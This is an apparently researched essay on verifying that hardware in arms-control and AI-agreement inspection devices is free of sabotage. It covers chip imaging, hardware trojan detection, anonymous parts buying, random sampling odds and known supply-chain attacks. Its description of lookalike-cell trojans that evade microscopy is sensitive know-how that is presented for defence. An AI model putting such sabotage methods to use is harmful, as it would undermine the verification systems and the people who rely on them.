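People have scrutinised Linux's millions of lines of code for decades and still found more than 1,000 security vulnerabilities in recent years, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025). Most such flaws are honest mistakes, and a deliberate one would probably be harder to spot. Baker and colleagues suggest using much smaller programs and formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program or circuit meets its specification. They called formal verification labour-intensive but expected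 AI to reduce the work. It would suit a 4,000-byte program well, though it can't show that the specification is right.

Publishing a design does not show that the device matches it. Baker and colleagues point out that an inspector who distrusts both the chip's designer and its manufacturer has to check that the hardware follows the claimed design and that the design has no backdoor. They also warn that an open security circuit inside a closed chip could be a decoy that the rest of the chip does not use.

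The chip's layout also has to follow from the published description. An inspector could rerun the design software and compare the results, but the software may produce a different layout each time. Designing a modern chip can also use between 20,000 and 100,000 processor cores, according to Baker and colleagues, though a chip with a few thousand gates would need far less computing power. The inspector can check the program by reading out the device's memory, but should use separate equipment where possible, because malicious firmware could report the approved program instead of the one the device contains.

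Andrew Huang, a hardware engineer known as "bunnie", has argued for years that these last two problems make hardware different from software. Someone who downloads an open program can check its hash against the published one and then run that very copy, but there is no equivalent for a chip. *Huang: Can We Build Trustable Hardware?* (Corbet, 2019) quotes an article in which Huang wrote that even the complete manufacturing drawings of a modern processor would be "meaningless without a practical method" of matching them to the chip.

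*Open Source is Insufficient to Solve Trust Problems in Hardware*, the summary of a talk by Huang and two colleagues, explains that checking a chip down to its transistors typically destroys it. The user must therefore check one chip and use another, or send a chip away for inspection and hope that nobody alters it on the way back. Security engineers call this a gap between time of check and time of use.

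Huang was writing about personal computers and phones, but the gap is worse in an arms control inspection, where a suspected cheater normally holds the device between the check and the measurement. A simple check that inspectors can repeat may therefore be more useful than a thorough one that they can do only once. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard for protecting AI laboratories against the most capable states, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) also call for physical inspection of critical hardware before its first use and periodically afterwards, with techniques such as X-rays, materials analysis and electrical tests.

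### Photographs and X-rays

The table lists the main physical checks, roughly from the cheapest to the most expensive.

| Check | What it can show | What it misses | Does the device survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Wrong or extra parts, changes to visible wiring | Everything inside a package | Yes |
| X-ray of a board | Hidden wiring, size of each chip | Circuits on the chip | Yes |
| Infrared imaging | Memory blocks and other large structures | Single gates on modern chips | Yes, if the back of the chip is exposed |
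| Delayering and electron microscopy | Gates and transistors | Some lookalike cells, most changes in chemical treatment | No |
| X-ray imaging at a synchrotron | Gates and transistors | Changes in chemical treatment | Yes, but the chip has to travel |

Photographs are quick and can cover all the wiring of a two-layer board, but they show very little about the chips. Huang (2023), in *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon*, describes a survey of memory cards that began with a faulty batch. All the cards were labelled as the same two-gigabyte product of the same brand. When Huang dissolved their plastic with acid, the chips inside varied greatly, and some of the cards seemed to come from unauthorised production. A state could certainly print labels as convincing as those of ordinary counterfeiters.

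An X-ray image of a board can reveal an extra part under a chip or a connection missing from the drawings. But silicon is nearly transparent to the X-rays used for luggage, and Huang notes that such an image shows the size of the chip inside a package and the position of its connecting wires, but not much about its transistors. The image might expose a careless substitute for a 6502, whose chip measures 3.9 by 4.3 millimetres, but a determined host would order a substitute of the right size.

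### Seeing through the back of a chip

Silicon blocks visible light but becomes transparent to infrared light at wavelengths between about 1,000 and 1,100 nanometres. Digital cameras can detect a little light in this range once the filter that normally blocks it is removed. Huang used both facts to develop a method called IRIS. A small infrared lamp shines through the back of a chip that is already attached to its board. The light reflects off the lowest layer of metal, next to the transistors, and a camera with a microscope lens records it. The signal is about 100 times weaker than with visible light, so each picture takes several seconds.

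An earlier team photographed a programmable chip in a similar way with a scanning laser system that cost roughly a million dollars. Huang used a modified consumer camera and two infrared lamps. Any inspectorate could afford this equipment, and so could independent researchers who want to check the inspectorate's work.

The sharpest picture in Huang's paper has a resolution of about 1.1 micrometres per pixel, close to the limit for this wavelength. A typical logic gate made with 28-nanometre technology is 0.8 micrometres tall, so the camera can't separate it from its neighbours. The camera can still show the memory blocks, the converters and the circuits around the chip's edge, which an inspector can count. The method also requires a package that leaves the back of the silicon uncovered. Such packages are common in phones, but an original 6502 has an opaque one.

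In March 2026, Huang began selling a board with a chip designed for this kind of inspection, the Baochip-1x. Huang (2026), in *Our Campaign Has Launched!*, calls it "mostly-open". On Crowd Supply's *Dabao Evaluation Board for Baochip-1x* page, Huang explains that everything that can compute on data is open to inspection and simulation, while some other components stay closed. Huang argues that waiting for factories to open their cell libraries would take too long. CNX Software's *Dabao board features open-source hardware Baochip-1x RISC-V MCU (Crowdfunding)* (2026) gives a starting price of $9.50 and notes that none of the popular boards it compared, including the Raspberry Pi Pico 2, has a chip with open logic that users can inspect this way.

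The most useful result so far concerns undeclared memory, which testers would not know to examine. In *On Reading SRAMs in IR Images, and Establishing Bounds on Trust*, a post on the blog bunnie studios, Huang explains that even the smallest standard memory block is far larger than the smallest detail an infrared image can resolve. The number of blocks visible on the Baochip-1x matches the number in its source code. An inspector can therefore put an upper limit on the chip's memory, which makes erasing or testing all of it more meaningful.

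This doesn't rule out a hidden switch, which may need only a few bits. In the same post, Huang asks whether an attacker could subtly add a few bytes of memory. The 2023 paper proposes combining infrared images with a self-test built into the chip. An altered chip could pass an ordinary self-test by using extra circuitry to supply the right answers. Huang's self-test would mix data from normal operation into the answer, so the extra circuitry would also have to store those data and would grow with every bit.

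By a rough calculation, a few bits would make it large enough to change the infrared image of a 28-nanometre chip. This is not an experimental result, and it assumes that the added gates sit together. Gates scattered across the chip would be much harder to notice.

A designer could also make the gates bigger. If their height grows in proportion to the technology, a gate on a 350-nanometre chip, an old type, would be about 10 micrometres tall:

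0.8 × 350 / 28 = 10

That is about nine pixels in Huang's sharpest image, enough to tell one gate from the next, though perhaps not to identify each one. A small processor made this way, in a package with its back exposed, would suit an information barrier better than the Baochip-1x. The Baochip-1x has two megabytes of working memory and runs at 350 megahertz (Halfacree, *Andrew "bunnie" Huang Prepares the "dabao," a Dev Board*), far more than a device like IBX II needs.

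The only way to see individual transistors without harming the chip requires X-rays from a synchrotron, a particle accelerator the size of a large building. Few synchrotrons exist, and Huang points out that many people would handle the chip on the way there and back. Kütt and Glaser plan to try high-resolution X-ray microscopy on the 6502. The 6502's features are about 8 micrometres wide, so the image can be much coarser than for a modern chip.

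### Rebuilding a chip from photographs

In delayering, a technician grinds or etches away a chip's layers one at a time and photographs each. For a chip as old as the 6502, photographs can even replace a published design. The original design documents are not available, so the circuit that enthusiasts reconstructed from photographs in the Visual 6502 project is used instead. The Monster 6502, the replica made of individual transistors, is based on that circuit.

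The replica helps check the circuit reconstructed from the photographs, since a serious mistake would probably stop it from working like a 6502. Hobbyists made the reconstruction independently of either side in an inspection, and anyone can examine it. However, it describes the chips they photographed, and the one in the device may be different. The converter and the other chips on the IBX II cards would need to be reconstructed and checked in the same way.

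Modern chips have features too small to see with visible light, so inspectors need an electron microscope to photograph them and a computer to compare the images with the design files. The best test of this method is *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Kison and colleagues, 2023). One of the researchers, Thorben Moos, had designed chips during his doctorate and had them made in four generations of technology, from 90 nanometres down to 28. Nobody could add a trojan to the finished chips, so Moos altered the design files. His colleagues then looked for differences between the chips and the files without knowing what he had changed or where (Ruhr University Bochum, *Detecting manipulations in microchips*).

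Moos made ten changes per chip at random positions. Puschner and colleagues reported that in four of the ten, one version had logic cells where the other had only filler, which takes up unused space. The other six swapped one type of logic cell for another. In total, the changes affected 40 of about 3.4 million cells.

The searchers milled away the back of each chip, dissolved the remaining silicon and took thousands of pictures of the bottom layer, where the cells are. Software joined the pictures and lined them up with the design file, correcting for a slight distortion. It then cropped the image of each cell and compared it with that of another cell with the same label. To find added cells, it searched for vias, the small vertical connections between layers, in places where the design had only filler.

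| Technology | Cells | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False alarms | Time for imaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | about 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | about 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 | about 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 | about 36 hours |

The searchers found 37 of the 40 changes and missed three replaced cells on the 28-nanometre chip. The software needed no more than about five hours per chip, so most of the machine time went into taking pictures. False alarms affected only about 0.015 percent of the cells, but someone has to examine each one. On the 28-nanometre chip, only seven of the 367 flagged cells were real changes. Dirt was part of the problem, because at this scale a speck of dust or a hair can cover a whole row of cells. The university expected a clean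 room and a better microscope to improve the results.

These figures are encouraging for an inspector, who has to find only one altered cell to reject a chip. If a trojan required six replaced cells and the method had an even chance of finding each one independently, it would miss all six only once in 64 tries. But Moos placed the changes at random, while a saboteur would choose cells that are hard to tell apart. The study also assumed that the original layout was harmless, so it tested only whether a chip matches its design.

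Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, used the published images to find out how much a careful saboteur could gain. They first improved the search by working out the typical positions of each cell type's vias from 50 examples, which removed most of the effects of dirt and noise. They then checked whether each cell on the chip fitted another type better than its labelled one. This method found all the planted changes, including the three that the original team had missed. It also reduced false alarms on every chip except the 65-nanometre one, where it misidentified bright spots in the images as vias.

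The same analysis showed that some cells with different functions have their vias in exactly the same places, a weakness that a better microscope won't fix. Dorschel and colleagues found five such pairs in the 28-nanometre library and one each in the 40- and 90-nanometre libraries. The 65-nanometre library had no exact matches, but some pairs came very close. In most of these pairs, one cell gives the opposite output of the other. Using design files, without manufacturing anything, they confirmed that swapping a few cells for their lookalikes could defeat a processor's security.

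A designer can defend against this by telling the layout software not to use any cell that has a double. A saboteur could still insert one of the forbidden cells, but it would no longer resemble the cell it replaced. For the 28-nanometre library, this meant giving up nine cell types, which increased the chip's area by only 0.013 percent and its power consumption by only 0.022 percent. Only someone who commissions a chip can use this defence, because a buyer of commercial components has to accept the cells that the manufacturer chose.

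Cells also resembled each other more on average in the 28-nanometre library than in the three older ones, which gives designers another reason to prefer old technology. Changes in the chemical treatment of the silicon, the type of trojan that worried the Princeton group, remain difficult to detect. Some electron microscope techniques can now reveal them, but Dorschel and colleagues expect that applying these to a whole chip would be expensive.

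Each of these tests destroys the chip it examines, so the result applies directly only to the sample. An inspector can extend it to the chip in the device only if the sample was chosen at random.

### How much to keep secret

Many makers of secure chips avoid publishing their designs. Huang describes the usual arrangement in phones and computers, where the user trusts the manufacturer but the manufacturer does not trust the user with the secret keys inside. Resistance to tampering then matters more than inspection, so the chip should be hard to open and understand, which would also stop an arms inspector from examining it.

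The argument for keeping the design secret is that publishing it helps a cheater prepare. A host with the full design can build its own copies and practise on them for years, testing which alterations go unnoticed or looking for a fake object that the program accepts.

Secrecy would not prevent this, because the host has to study the device before allowing it near a warhead. If the inspector withheld the design, the host would refuse the device or take it apart to learn how it works. Only outside experts would then lack access to the design, and they are the people most likely to report a flaw to both sides.

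Experience with closed products doesn't favour secrecy either. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in the security features of Intel and AMD processors, and a graduate student who used a laptop to defeat a certified Intel security module in 2020. One specialist they interviewed knew of a laboratory that did about 90 percent of its attack testing on open hardware, because it was easier to study and its makers were more willing to fix problems. This is only an anecdote, but it suggests that publishing a design attracts skilled scrutiny. Linux's record shows that scrutiny works slowly on large designs, so openness is most valuable for a device that is also simple.

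Baker and colleagues recommend being open about the device and more cautious about the tests. Their proposal is for monitors for AI data centres, and nobody has yet tried the whole arrangement. All parties would use the same open-source design, which would be as simple as possible and perhaps developed jointly. The host would scan every device for additions, take a random sample apart and oversee manufacturing and assembly. The inspector could rely on its own trusted suppliers, similar examinations and enclosures that reveal tampering.

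The inspector could hide its test questions from the host, but this worries the host because a cleverly designed test could extract secrets. Baker and colleagues answer that the host can limit the output to very little, such as a pass or fail, and that a program both sides have approved can restrict what the tests can do. The inspector could also disclose more of its tests, but the host could then more easily pass them while breaking the rules.

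Cryptographers have long held that a system should stay secure even when an opponent knows everything about it except the key, because a key is easier to change than a design. The same division between a public design and a secret key works for warhead inspections. The inspector's equivalents of a key are the random settings in a series of tests and the choice of which copies to take apart, and both can change for every inspection.

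The parts list is an exception. The two sides should publish it only after they have bought their parts, including spares and samples for comparison, so that a saboteur does not learn in advance which chips to alter.

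## Buying parts without revealing their purpose

Keeping the parts list secret until the purchase is over makes sabotage harder, because an altered chip can spoil an inspection only if it ends up in the inspection device. A supplier who doesn't know who is buying a chip, or why, can either alter every copy it sells or alter a few and hope that the right customer gets one.

Tony Sager, a former bug hunter at the US National Security Agency (NSA), told the journalist Krebs (2018) that a saboteur who controls a component often cannot tell where it will end up or make sure that the intended victim uses it, and that the risk of exposure grows with the number of altered copies. Attackers have therefore usually preferred to target particular machines during distribution.

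A rough calculation shows how quickly the risk grows. Suppose that each altered chip has a 1 in 100,000 chance of reaching a customer who examines it closely enough to notice. The chance that somebody discovers the alteration among n copies is then:

P = 1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^n

This is 0.2 percent for 200 copies and over 99.99 percent for a million. Nobody knows the true chance per copy, which could be far smaller for a well-hidden change.

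Sager also mentions that a spy who bugs every copy has to sort through a mass of stolen data. That difficulty does not protect an inspection device, because a hidden switch does not need to send anything back. Keeping the chip's maker ignorant of the circuit does protect the device, because the maker then has little to base a trigger on. For example, the maker of a chip with four AND gates cannot tell whether the signals will come from a washing machine or a neutron counter.

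The host is harder to guard against than an outside supplier because it helps design the device and so knows the parts list long before the public does. But it does not know which shop the buyers will visit or which copies they will pick up, so it would have to get altered chips into every likely shop before the purchase. A host whose own factories make the chip could tamper with it much more easily, so the two sides should choose parts from manufacturers in other countries.

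### Who proposed it

Kouzes and Fuller's "anonymous buy" of 2001 was for mass-market software. *Use of Commercially Available Software in an Attribute Measurement System* (MacArthur, Bracken and colleagues, 2005) describes how it might work. Someone would buy several shrink-wrapped copies of an operating system from any vendor, install one and give the others to all the parties to examine.

Tolk (2007), in *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers*, extended the idea to hardware and recommended buying everything anonymously when possible, including the compilers. Dale and colleagues suggested having a third party make the purchases. None of these papers proposes buying in a third country, as American embassies do for their own equipment. Applying that practice to inspections would be a small extension.

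Sandia National Laboratories has bought parts in a similar way, on a large scale, for its own high-reliability systems. *Trusted COTS Program* (2011) lists anonymity, rapid purchases and "life of program buys" as key strategies for preserving trust in a commercial off-the-shelf (COTS) supply chain that Sandia doesn't control. Starting in July 2007, Sandia's first such project stored more than 3 million parts of 342 types, almost 9,000 per type on average. Of the more than 335,000 parts built into assemblies, about 21 failed, a rate of 63 per million. That is good evidence that ordinary commercial parts are reliable enough, but not that they are free of sabotage.

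### Commercial components and commercial instruments

Several of the same laboratories also warn against commercial products. Karpius and Williams write that the goals of profit and authentication are "essentially completely at odds", yet their design uses 7400-series logic chips and commercial preamplifiers. The two positions are consistent if one distinguishes commercial components from commercial instruments. A component is a single mass-produced part, such as a logic chip or a converter. An instrument is a finished product, such as a spectrometer or a computer, with its own firmware and extra functions.

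NG-AMS was a test of commercial instruments. Its detectors, signal-processing electronics, computer, enclosure and most of its software were commercial. Dale and colleagues justify this choice by arguing that manufacturers make money by pleasing their customers and have no motive to subvert a treaty. The products were also dependable. According to White, the team calculated an 82.5 percent probability that the system would run for ten years without a replacement part.

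Some features that the manufacturers had added for other customers conflicted with the system's security needs. The team had to remove them, so the result was no longer the standard product that other users had tested. A custom script operated the analysis programs by imitating a keyboard and mouse. The system started from a CD with about 400 megabytes of software. In the American demonstration system of 2000, each computer's software would have fitted on a floppy disk, which holds less than 1.5 megabytes.

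Buying anonymously was also less practical than the team had hoped. Dale and colleagues note that some radiation equipment is so specialised that the manufacturer assembles it only after receiving an order. The manufacturer then knows who the customer is and may guess what the equipment is for.

Even an anonymous buyer would have received software whose two main analysis programs came from Los Alamos, a nuclear weapons laboratory, before a company sold them. In 2005, MacArthur and colleagues raised the concern that such software could contain a hidden function, but they expected that years of use around the world would have exposed it. However, a hidden function could stay inactive until it receives a secret trigger, which ordinary use is no more likely to supply than a test is.

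Buying a product anonymously hides the buyer but not what the product does. The maker of a gamma-ray analyser knows that every copy will process gamma-ray spectra. It could put the same hidden switch in all of them, and customers who never measure a warhead would see nothing wrong. The argument for anonymous purchase is therefore stronger for general-purpose components than for radiation instruments, even when both come from an ordinary shop.

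Commercial instruments have become harder to check. Polack and colleagues think the limited equipment available around the year 2000 might have been acceptable for sensitive measurements, but most products now have smartphone interfaces and wireless data transfer. Buyers often cannot find out what is inside the products they buy. A workshop report from the National Academies found that suppliers of embedded systems (small computers built into other equipment) rarely give the US Defense Department their design documents or a record of where the parts came from.

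Older products can also be unsuitable. Karpius and Williams considered the MCA-166, a one-kilogram analyser that the International Atomic Energy Agency had used for many years. They found its performance acceptable and its electronics fairly simple, but rejected it because it needed an external computer with sophisticated software.

Adapting a commercial instrument can save time. *Fission Meter Information Barrier Attribute Measurement System* (Kerr, Decman and colleagues, 2018) describes how Livermore adapted a portable neutron counter, originally developed for counter-terrorism, for a joint exercise with the United Kingdom in 2011. The team had a working system quickly because it had to write only the software. However, the counting board offered five modes, and analysts had historically used just one of them to characterise neutron sources. For a later trial, the team installed a board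 that records the time of every neutron and sends the data to a laptop through a USB port. This makes the measurement more robust but gives an inspector more to check.

Kerr and colleagues say this board and the analysis software most need authentication, while the detector tubes and preamplifiers are much like those in any other neutron counter. They propose redesigning the board with fewer functions, which would put a custom board inside a commercial instrument.

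Custom electronics also have drawbacks. Dale and colleagues point out that the institution that builds them has to do all the testing and documentation, and that their long-term reliability is unknown. They expect every attribute system to combine custom and commercial parts, since few teams could make their own germanium crystals or microprocessors. Their design therefore uses mostly custom electronics with commercial components on the boards, as the UK–Norway device did.

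This mixture cannot hide everything from suppliers, because ordering a custom board means showing the factory its layout. An inspector can accept that for a simple two-layer board. Buying anonymously matters most for the chips, which are much harder to examine.

### How to make the purchase

Organisations outside arms control have written the most practical rules. The U.S. Department of State's *5 FAH-2 H-830 Procurement* (2007) covers equipment for the secure areas of embassies, and it allows three methods:

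- **Random purchase.** The embassy identifies several sellers, usually at least three, that have the item on the shelf, and chooses one at random. An American with a security clearance picks the units and takes them away at once. The seller has no warning.
- **Third-country purchase.** The embassy sends a classified message to an American post in another country. Staff there pick the item at random from a shop's stock and send it back by courier or diplomatic pouch.
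- **Blind procurement.** An office in the United States buys the item. The seller does not know where it is going, and the embassy does not know who sold it.

The rules allow random purchase of electronics only where the technical threat is low or medium, and equipment for an embassy's communications centre must come from the United States. If the State Department does not trust local shops in the most hostile countries, an inspector should not buy parts in the host's country.

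*Hardware Procurement*, the security company Distrust's guide to buying computers, calls for two people to go together and choose among several stores by rolling a die, so that an insider cannot plant a doctored machine in advance. They put the purchase in a transparent bag that reveals tampering. Sager says that Sandia similarly assumes in its nuclear weapons work that one person may be working for the other side, and never leaves anyone in control unobserved.

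An inspection agreement could combine these rules with Tolk's advice as follows:

1. The two sides agree on exact part numbers and on a quantity that will last for the whole agreement, including spares and samples. They keep the list secret.
2. They identify at least three sellers, outside both countries, that have the parts in stock.
3. Two buyers, one from each side, draw a seller by lot on the day. They pay as ordinary customers and carry the parts away.
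4. Before leaving, they seal the parts in numbered bags and record the seller, date, quantity and lot code (the manufacturer's mark for a production batch).
5. Staff from both sides store the bags together and number the parts. They then draw lots to decide which parts go into devices, which go to laboratories and which become spares.

Sending one buyer from each side avoids an argument about who had the parts last. If each side bought half the stock alone, it would have to treat the other side's half as suspect.

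The two sides should buy all the parts within a short period, because once the design is public, a later order for the same unusual combination could reveal its purpose. *AVNG Authentication Features* (Thron, MacArthur et al., 2010) reports that for the Russian-built AVNG attribute system, Russian and American experts instead discussed the purchase of parts at joint meetings over several years. This made the Americans familiar with the device, but a long discussion of exact parts also gives a saboteur time to prepare. The experts could discuss the types of part openly and choose the seller on the day of purchase.

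Tolk would like critical chips to come from a single lot, where practical, because identical chips are easier to compare. But one altered lot would then affect every device. Buying two or three lots and sampling each separately is a reasonable compromise, though it needs more laboratory work because chips from different lots can differ for reasons other than tampering.

Using a middleman to hide the buyer from the manufacturer requires care, because the buyer may then not know who made the parts. The Intercept (2021) found that American agencies, including branches of the military, had bought Chinese surveillance cameras that the law barred from government systems. The agencies bought the cameras through American resellers, who often had little basis for assuring them that the cameras complied.

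### Drawing boards by lot

Careful buying does not protect parts from tampering in storage or during assembly, so the two sides also need random selection. Suppose they have 200 finished boards. The inspectors draw 20 to take apart at home, and one more goes into the device. If somebody has altered 20 of the 200, the chance that the sample contains none of them is:

(180/200) × (179/199) × … × (161/181) = 10.9%

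The sample therefore reveals the tampering 89 percent of the time. Examining 27 boards would raise this to 95 percent. But if only one board is altered, a sample of 20 contains it 10 percent of the time, and the inspectors would have to destroy 190 boards to reach 95 percent.

If the host could choose which board goes into the device, it would therefore need to alter only one, and would succeed nine times out of ten. The defence is to draw that board by lot as well. The host can then cheat only if an altered board is left out of the sample and is also drawn for the device.

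| Altered boards out of 200 | Examining 20 misses them all | They escape and one is in the device |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.5% |
| 9 | 38% | 1.9% |
| 20 | 11% | 1.2% |
| 50 | 0.2% | 0.06% |

The host's chance of getting an altered board into the device without one appearing in the sample is highest with nine altered boards, and even then it is below 2 percent. Altering more would make the device more likely to include one, but the greater risk of one appearing in the sample would outweigh that.

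The inspectors' odds are worse over a long agreement. If the host can recognise its own altered boards, it can behave honestly until the draw puts one in the device. Suppose ten boards go into use over the years and the inspectors still examine only 20. The host's best chance of getting at least one altered board into use undetected is then about 16 percent, which it achieves by altering seven boards. Examining 60 boards instead of 20 reduces this chance to about 7 percent.

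All these figures assume that the laboratory recognises every altered board it examines. If it recognises only half, the chance of missing all 20 altered boards rises from 11 percent to about a third. Random selection only moves the examination to a place where the inspectors have time and privacy, and the examination must still be good enough to find alterations. MacArthur, Hauck and colleagues (2010) note in *Random Selection as a Confidence-Building Tool* that people often treat random selection as a panacea.

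Privacy is valuable in itself. Karpius and Williams warn that a host that watches the inspectors' methods can design an alteration to evade those methods. Ideally, Karpius and Williams would like a device that fits in a backpack, so inspectors can carry a copy home themselves.

Large samples are affordable only if the parts are cheap. Dale and colleagues put the price of a typical neutron counter at $250,000 or more, and it is so large that it would have to travel as freight, out of the inspectors' sight. They proposed dividing the counter into small interchangeable slabs, so that inspectors could take one or two home. MacArthur and colleagues add that modules shouldn't be too small, because people lose track of small things.

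The method's weak point is keeping track of the device and the samples after the draw. Dale and colleagues considered having inspectors watch the device continuously, but noted that stage magicians regularly make attentive people miss a swap. Drawing new modules every morning would remove the need to trust overnight seals, but it would use up a very large stock. They thought it more practical to draw once per visit and protect the device at night with seals and cameras.

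### When every copy has the same flaw

Random selection detects differences between copies. If a manufacturer has put the same hidden function in every chip, the chip in the laboratory matches the one in the device, and drawing more samples does not help. Tolk recommends comparing hardware with a "golden copy" bought through a trusted channel, but a golden copy from the same production run would contain the same hidden function.

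The laboratory then has to understand the chip rather than compare it with another. This is realistic for a logic chip with a few gates, and one sample would be enough. It would be very laborious for a modern microcontroller, so the buyer relies mainly on the manufacturer's fear of discovery. The two sides could also compare chips from different makers or use chips made before the device was designed, as Kütt and Glaser do with the 6502.

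This problem is clearest in software, because every copy of a commercial program is normally identical. Buying copies from ten shops can reveal that somebody has altered one of them, but it doesn't protect against whoever wrote the program. This objection to the Los Alamos programs in NG-AMS went unanswered.

### What went wrong in known cases

Documents from the NSA whistleblower Edward Snowden, reported by The Intercept (2019), show that intelligence services of the United States and its allies systematically subverted technology supply chains. The Privacy Issue describes one method, in which staff diverted deliveries of network equipment to "load stations", where they opened the boxes, added hardware and repacked them. The manufacturer did not have to take part. The interceptors knew where each box was going, and buyers withhold that information when they take parts from a shelf and carry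 them home.

Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold encryption machines to more than 100 governments. From 1970 the American and West German intelligence services secretly owned it, and they weakened many of the machines so they could read the messages. The customers had assumed that a commercial company in a neutral country had no stake in their secrets, which is close to the original argument for NG-AMS. Buying the machines anonymously would have helped little, because the owners knew that governments used them for secret messages and could weaken a whole model. A published design would have given independent cryptographers a chance to find the weakness.

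In September 2024, thousands of pagers belonging to members of the armed group Hezbollah exploded in Lebanon, killing and injuring members and bystanders. Israel had hidden explosives in the pagers and sold them to the group through front companies. It knew who the buyer was because it had set up the sale for Hezbollah. Picking pagers at random from the consignment would not have helped, because all of them were rigged.

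In each case the saboteur knew either the customer or the product's sensitive use. None of the cases involved simple logic chips that an unknown customer had picked from a shop's ordinary stock. This is mildly encouraging, though successful sabotage of that kind might never become public. Tampering at the factory is also a concern, because American intelligence agencies judged, according to The Intercept, that China was skilled at corrupting the software closest to a computer's hardware there. A plain logic chip has no such software, which is another reason to prefer it.

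### Counterfeits and old stock

Anonymous buying is compatible with paperwork, the usual defence against counterfeits, as long as the buyer can trace a chip back to the factory without the factory being able to trace it to the buyer. Virginia Tech's *Counterfeit Parts*, which applies American defence-contract rules, requires a certificate of origin for every electronic part and a single lot or date code for each type. Sager likewise regards the ability to trace a part to its source as a strong deterrent. Buying from the ordinary stock of a distributor that the manufacturer has authorised comes close to providing both traceability and anonymity.

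Other sellers are riskier. The US Semiconductor Industry Association describes how people remove used chips from scrapped circuit boards and mark them as new or as faster models. Tens of thousands of independent brokers sell chips through websites, and a dishonest one can quickly change its name and address. Discontinued parts are a particular problem because, as Accuris notes, manufacturers of long-lived equipment have to buy them on the open market.

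Counterfeiters usually just want money, but their parts can still ruin an inspection. A worn-out chip may fail during a visit that took months to arrange. If a laboratory opens five samples and finds two different circuits, it cannot easily tell fraud from sabotage, so the inspector would have to reject the lot. This is another reason to examine samples before assembling any devices.

Counterfeiting also makes it harder to prove the age of an old processor, since counterfeiters reprint the dates on chip packages. A chip still in its original computer, with a record of the owners, is better evidence of age, though not conclusive against a state willing to manufacture a copy.

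Old chips are also harder to buy unnoticed, because few dealers have them and an order for several hundred would stand out. A host that knew of the plan could become one of the dealers. Popular modern microcontrollers are easy to buy unnoticed, but they lack the protection that an old chip's age provides.

States could get some of both advantages by buying early. If two governments bought ordinary microcontrollers and logic chips now and kept them under joint seal, the chips would predate any device designed for a later treaty. Storage need not be an obstacle, since Sandia developed its purchasing methods for systems that may lie unused for more than 20 years. The seals would have to hold throughout, and inspectors would still need to draw samples when they opened the store.

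## Applying the approach to AI chips

Some proposals for agreements on AI would make the host's own AI chips report how the host uses them. In the approach Baker and colleagues describe, secure boot lets a chip start only with approved firmware and an approved operating system. That software would log the chip's work, and the chip would sign the log with a private key that its owner cannot read. An inspector could then check, for example, that a company had trained a model only on the data it declared. With an outside device, the inspector would have to infer this from power use or network traffic.

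The host's chip would then be both the item under inspection and the measuring device. Some AI chips already have the necessary features. NVIDIA's Rubin GPU includes Confidential Computing, which is meant to protect data even while the chip is processing them. The UK AI Security Institute has used such features to pilot confidential safety tests with the AI company Anthropic. But the parties in that pilot were cooperating, and *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) points out that today's secure hardware relies on the manufacturer being honest. An inspector from a rival state cannot assume the manufacturer is honest.

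### A chip too complex to test

Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems brought in $20 billion in their first quarter on sale, according to Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. NVIDIA puts the number of transistors in each Rubin GPU at 336 billion, on two pieces of silicon in one package. Compared with the 6502 in IBX II, that is:

336,000,000,000 / 4,237 ≈ 79 million times as many

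The memory stacks in the same package add another 2.5 trillion transistors, according to the trade site Wccftech. They hold up to 288 gigabytes, so the number of possible memory states has about 690 billion digits.

Leaving out unneeded functions would not help much. A Rubin GPU has some circuits that a given AI job may not use, such as a video decoder, but most of its transistors do arithmetic or hold data, and removing them would make the chip slower. However, the chip has 224 processing units of the same kind, so someone who understands one largely understands the others. A laboratory would still have to image all of them, because someone could have altered only one. But it could compare the units with each other, which would be useful if it had no trustworthy design file.

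Ordinary testing misses even accidental faults in such chips. The *Report for NSF Workshop on AI for Electronic Design Automation* (2026) estimates that defective data-centre chips pass factory tests at least ten times as often as the industry aims for. A hidden switch designed to pass those tests would be even harder to find.

The GPU also depends on other chips. In NVIDIA's original description of the Vera Rubin platform, the GPU works with five other new chips, including a processor that manages data and several networking chips. Baker and colleagues have the same security concerns about the other fast chips in a cluster, especially the processors that give the GPUs instructions.

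### A closed design and few suppliers

Baker and colleagues suggest several ways to deal with a secret design. The company could publish it or build the chip from parts that are already open. The inspector could insist on a designer and factory it trusts, though the host might then distrust them. The company could also disclose the design confidentially to a program that checks it and releases only the result, but the computer running that program needs trustworthy chips too.

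Baker and colleagues offer companies some reassurance, since customers might value a chip whose security others can check, and thieves have reportedly already taken much of the design information for leading AI chips. *Potentials and Pitfalls of Applying Federated Learning in Hardware Assurance* (2026) notes that many chipmakers rely on design blocks from other firms, so even a willing company would need permission from those firms as well as from the factory that owns the cell drawings.

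Some AI accelerators have openly published designs, including NVIDIA's NVDLA. *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (2026) used NVDLA to study how language models could help engineers find security flaws. The case study focused on one module, which passes configuration commands to the rest of the chip. An open accelerator could be useful for checking work, but no leading AI company would train its models on one as small as NVDLA.

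Anonymous buying gives little protection, because everyone knows what an AI accelerator is for, and the few buyers who order large numbers are well known. Export controls also make anonymity harder, since the United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China according to who will use them and for what. An inspector could still buy a few chips through intermediaries to check whether the host's chips were specially made.

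In an agreement between the United States and China, the two sides would dispute the choice of supplier. Chinese inspectors would have reason to distrust Nvidia's chips in an American data centre, and American inspectors would have reason to distrust Huawei's chips in a Chinese one. NIST's *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025) places the risk of hardware trojans mainly in design and manufacturing, before the host receives the chip.

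An advantage of having few suppliers is that inspectors would have only a few factories to watch, and a security feature that one company adopted could reach much of the world's AI hardware. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, warns that supply may not stay this concentrated long enough for such features to be developed.

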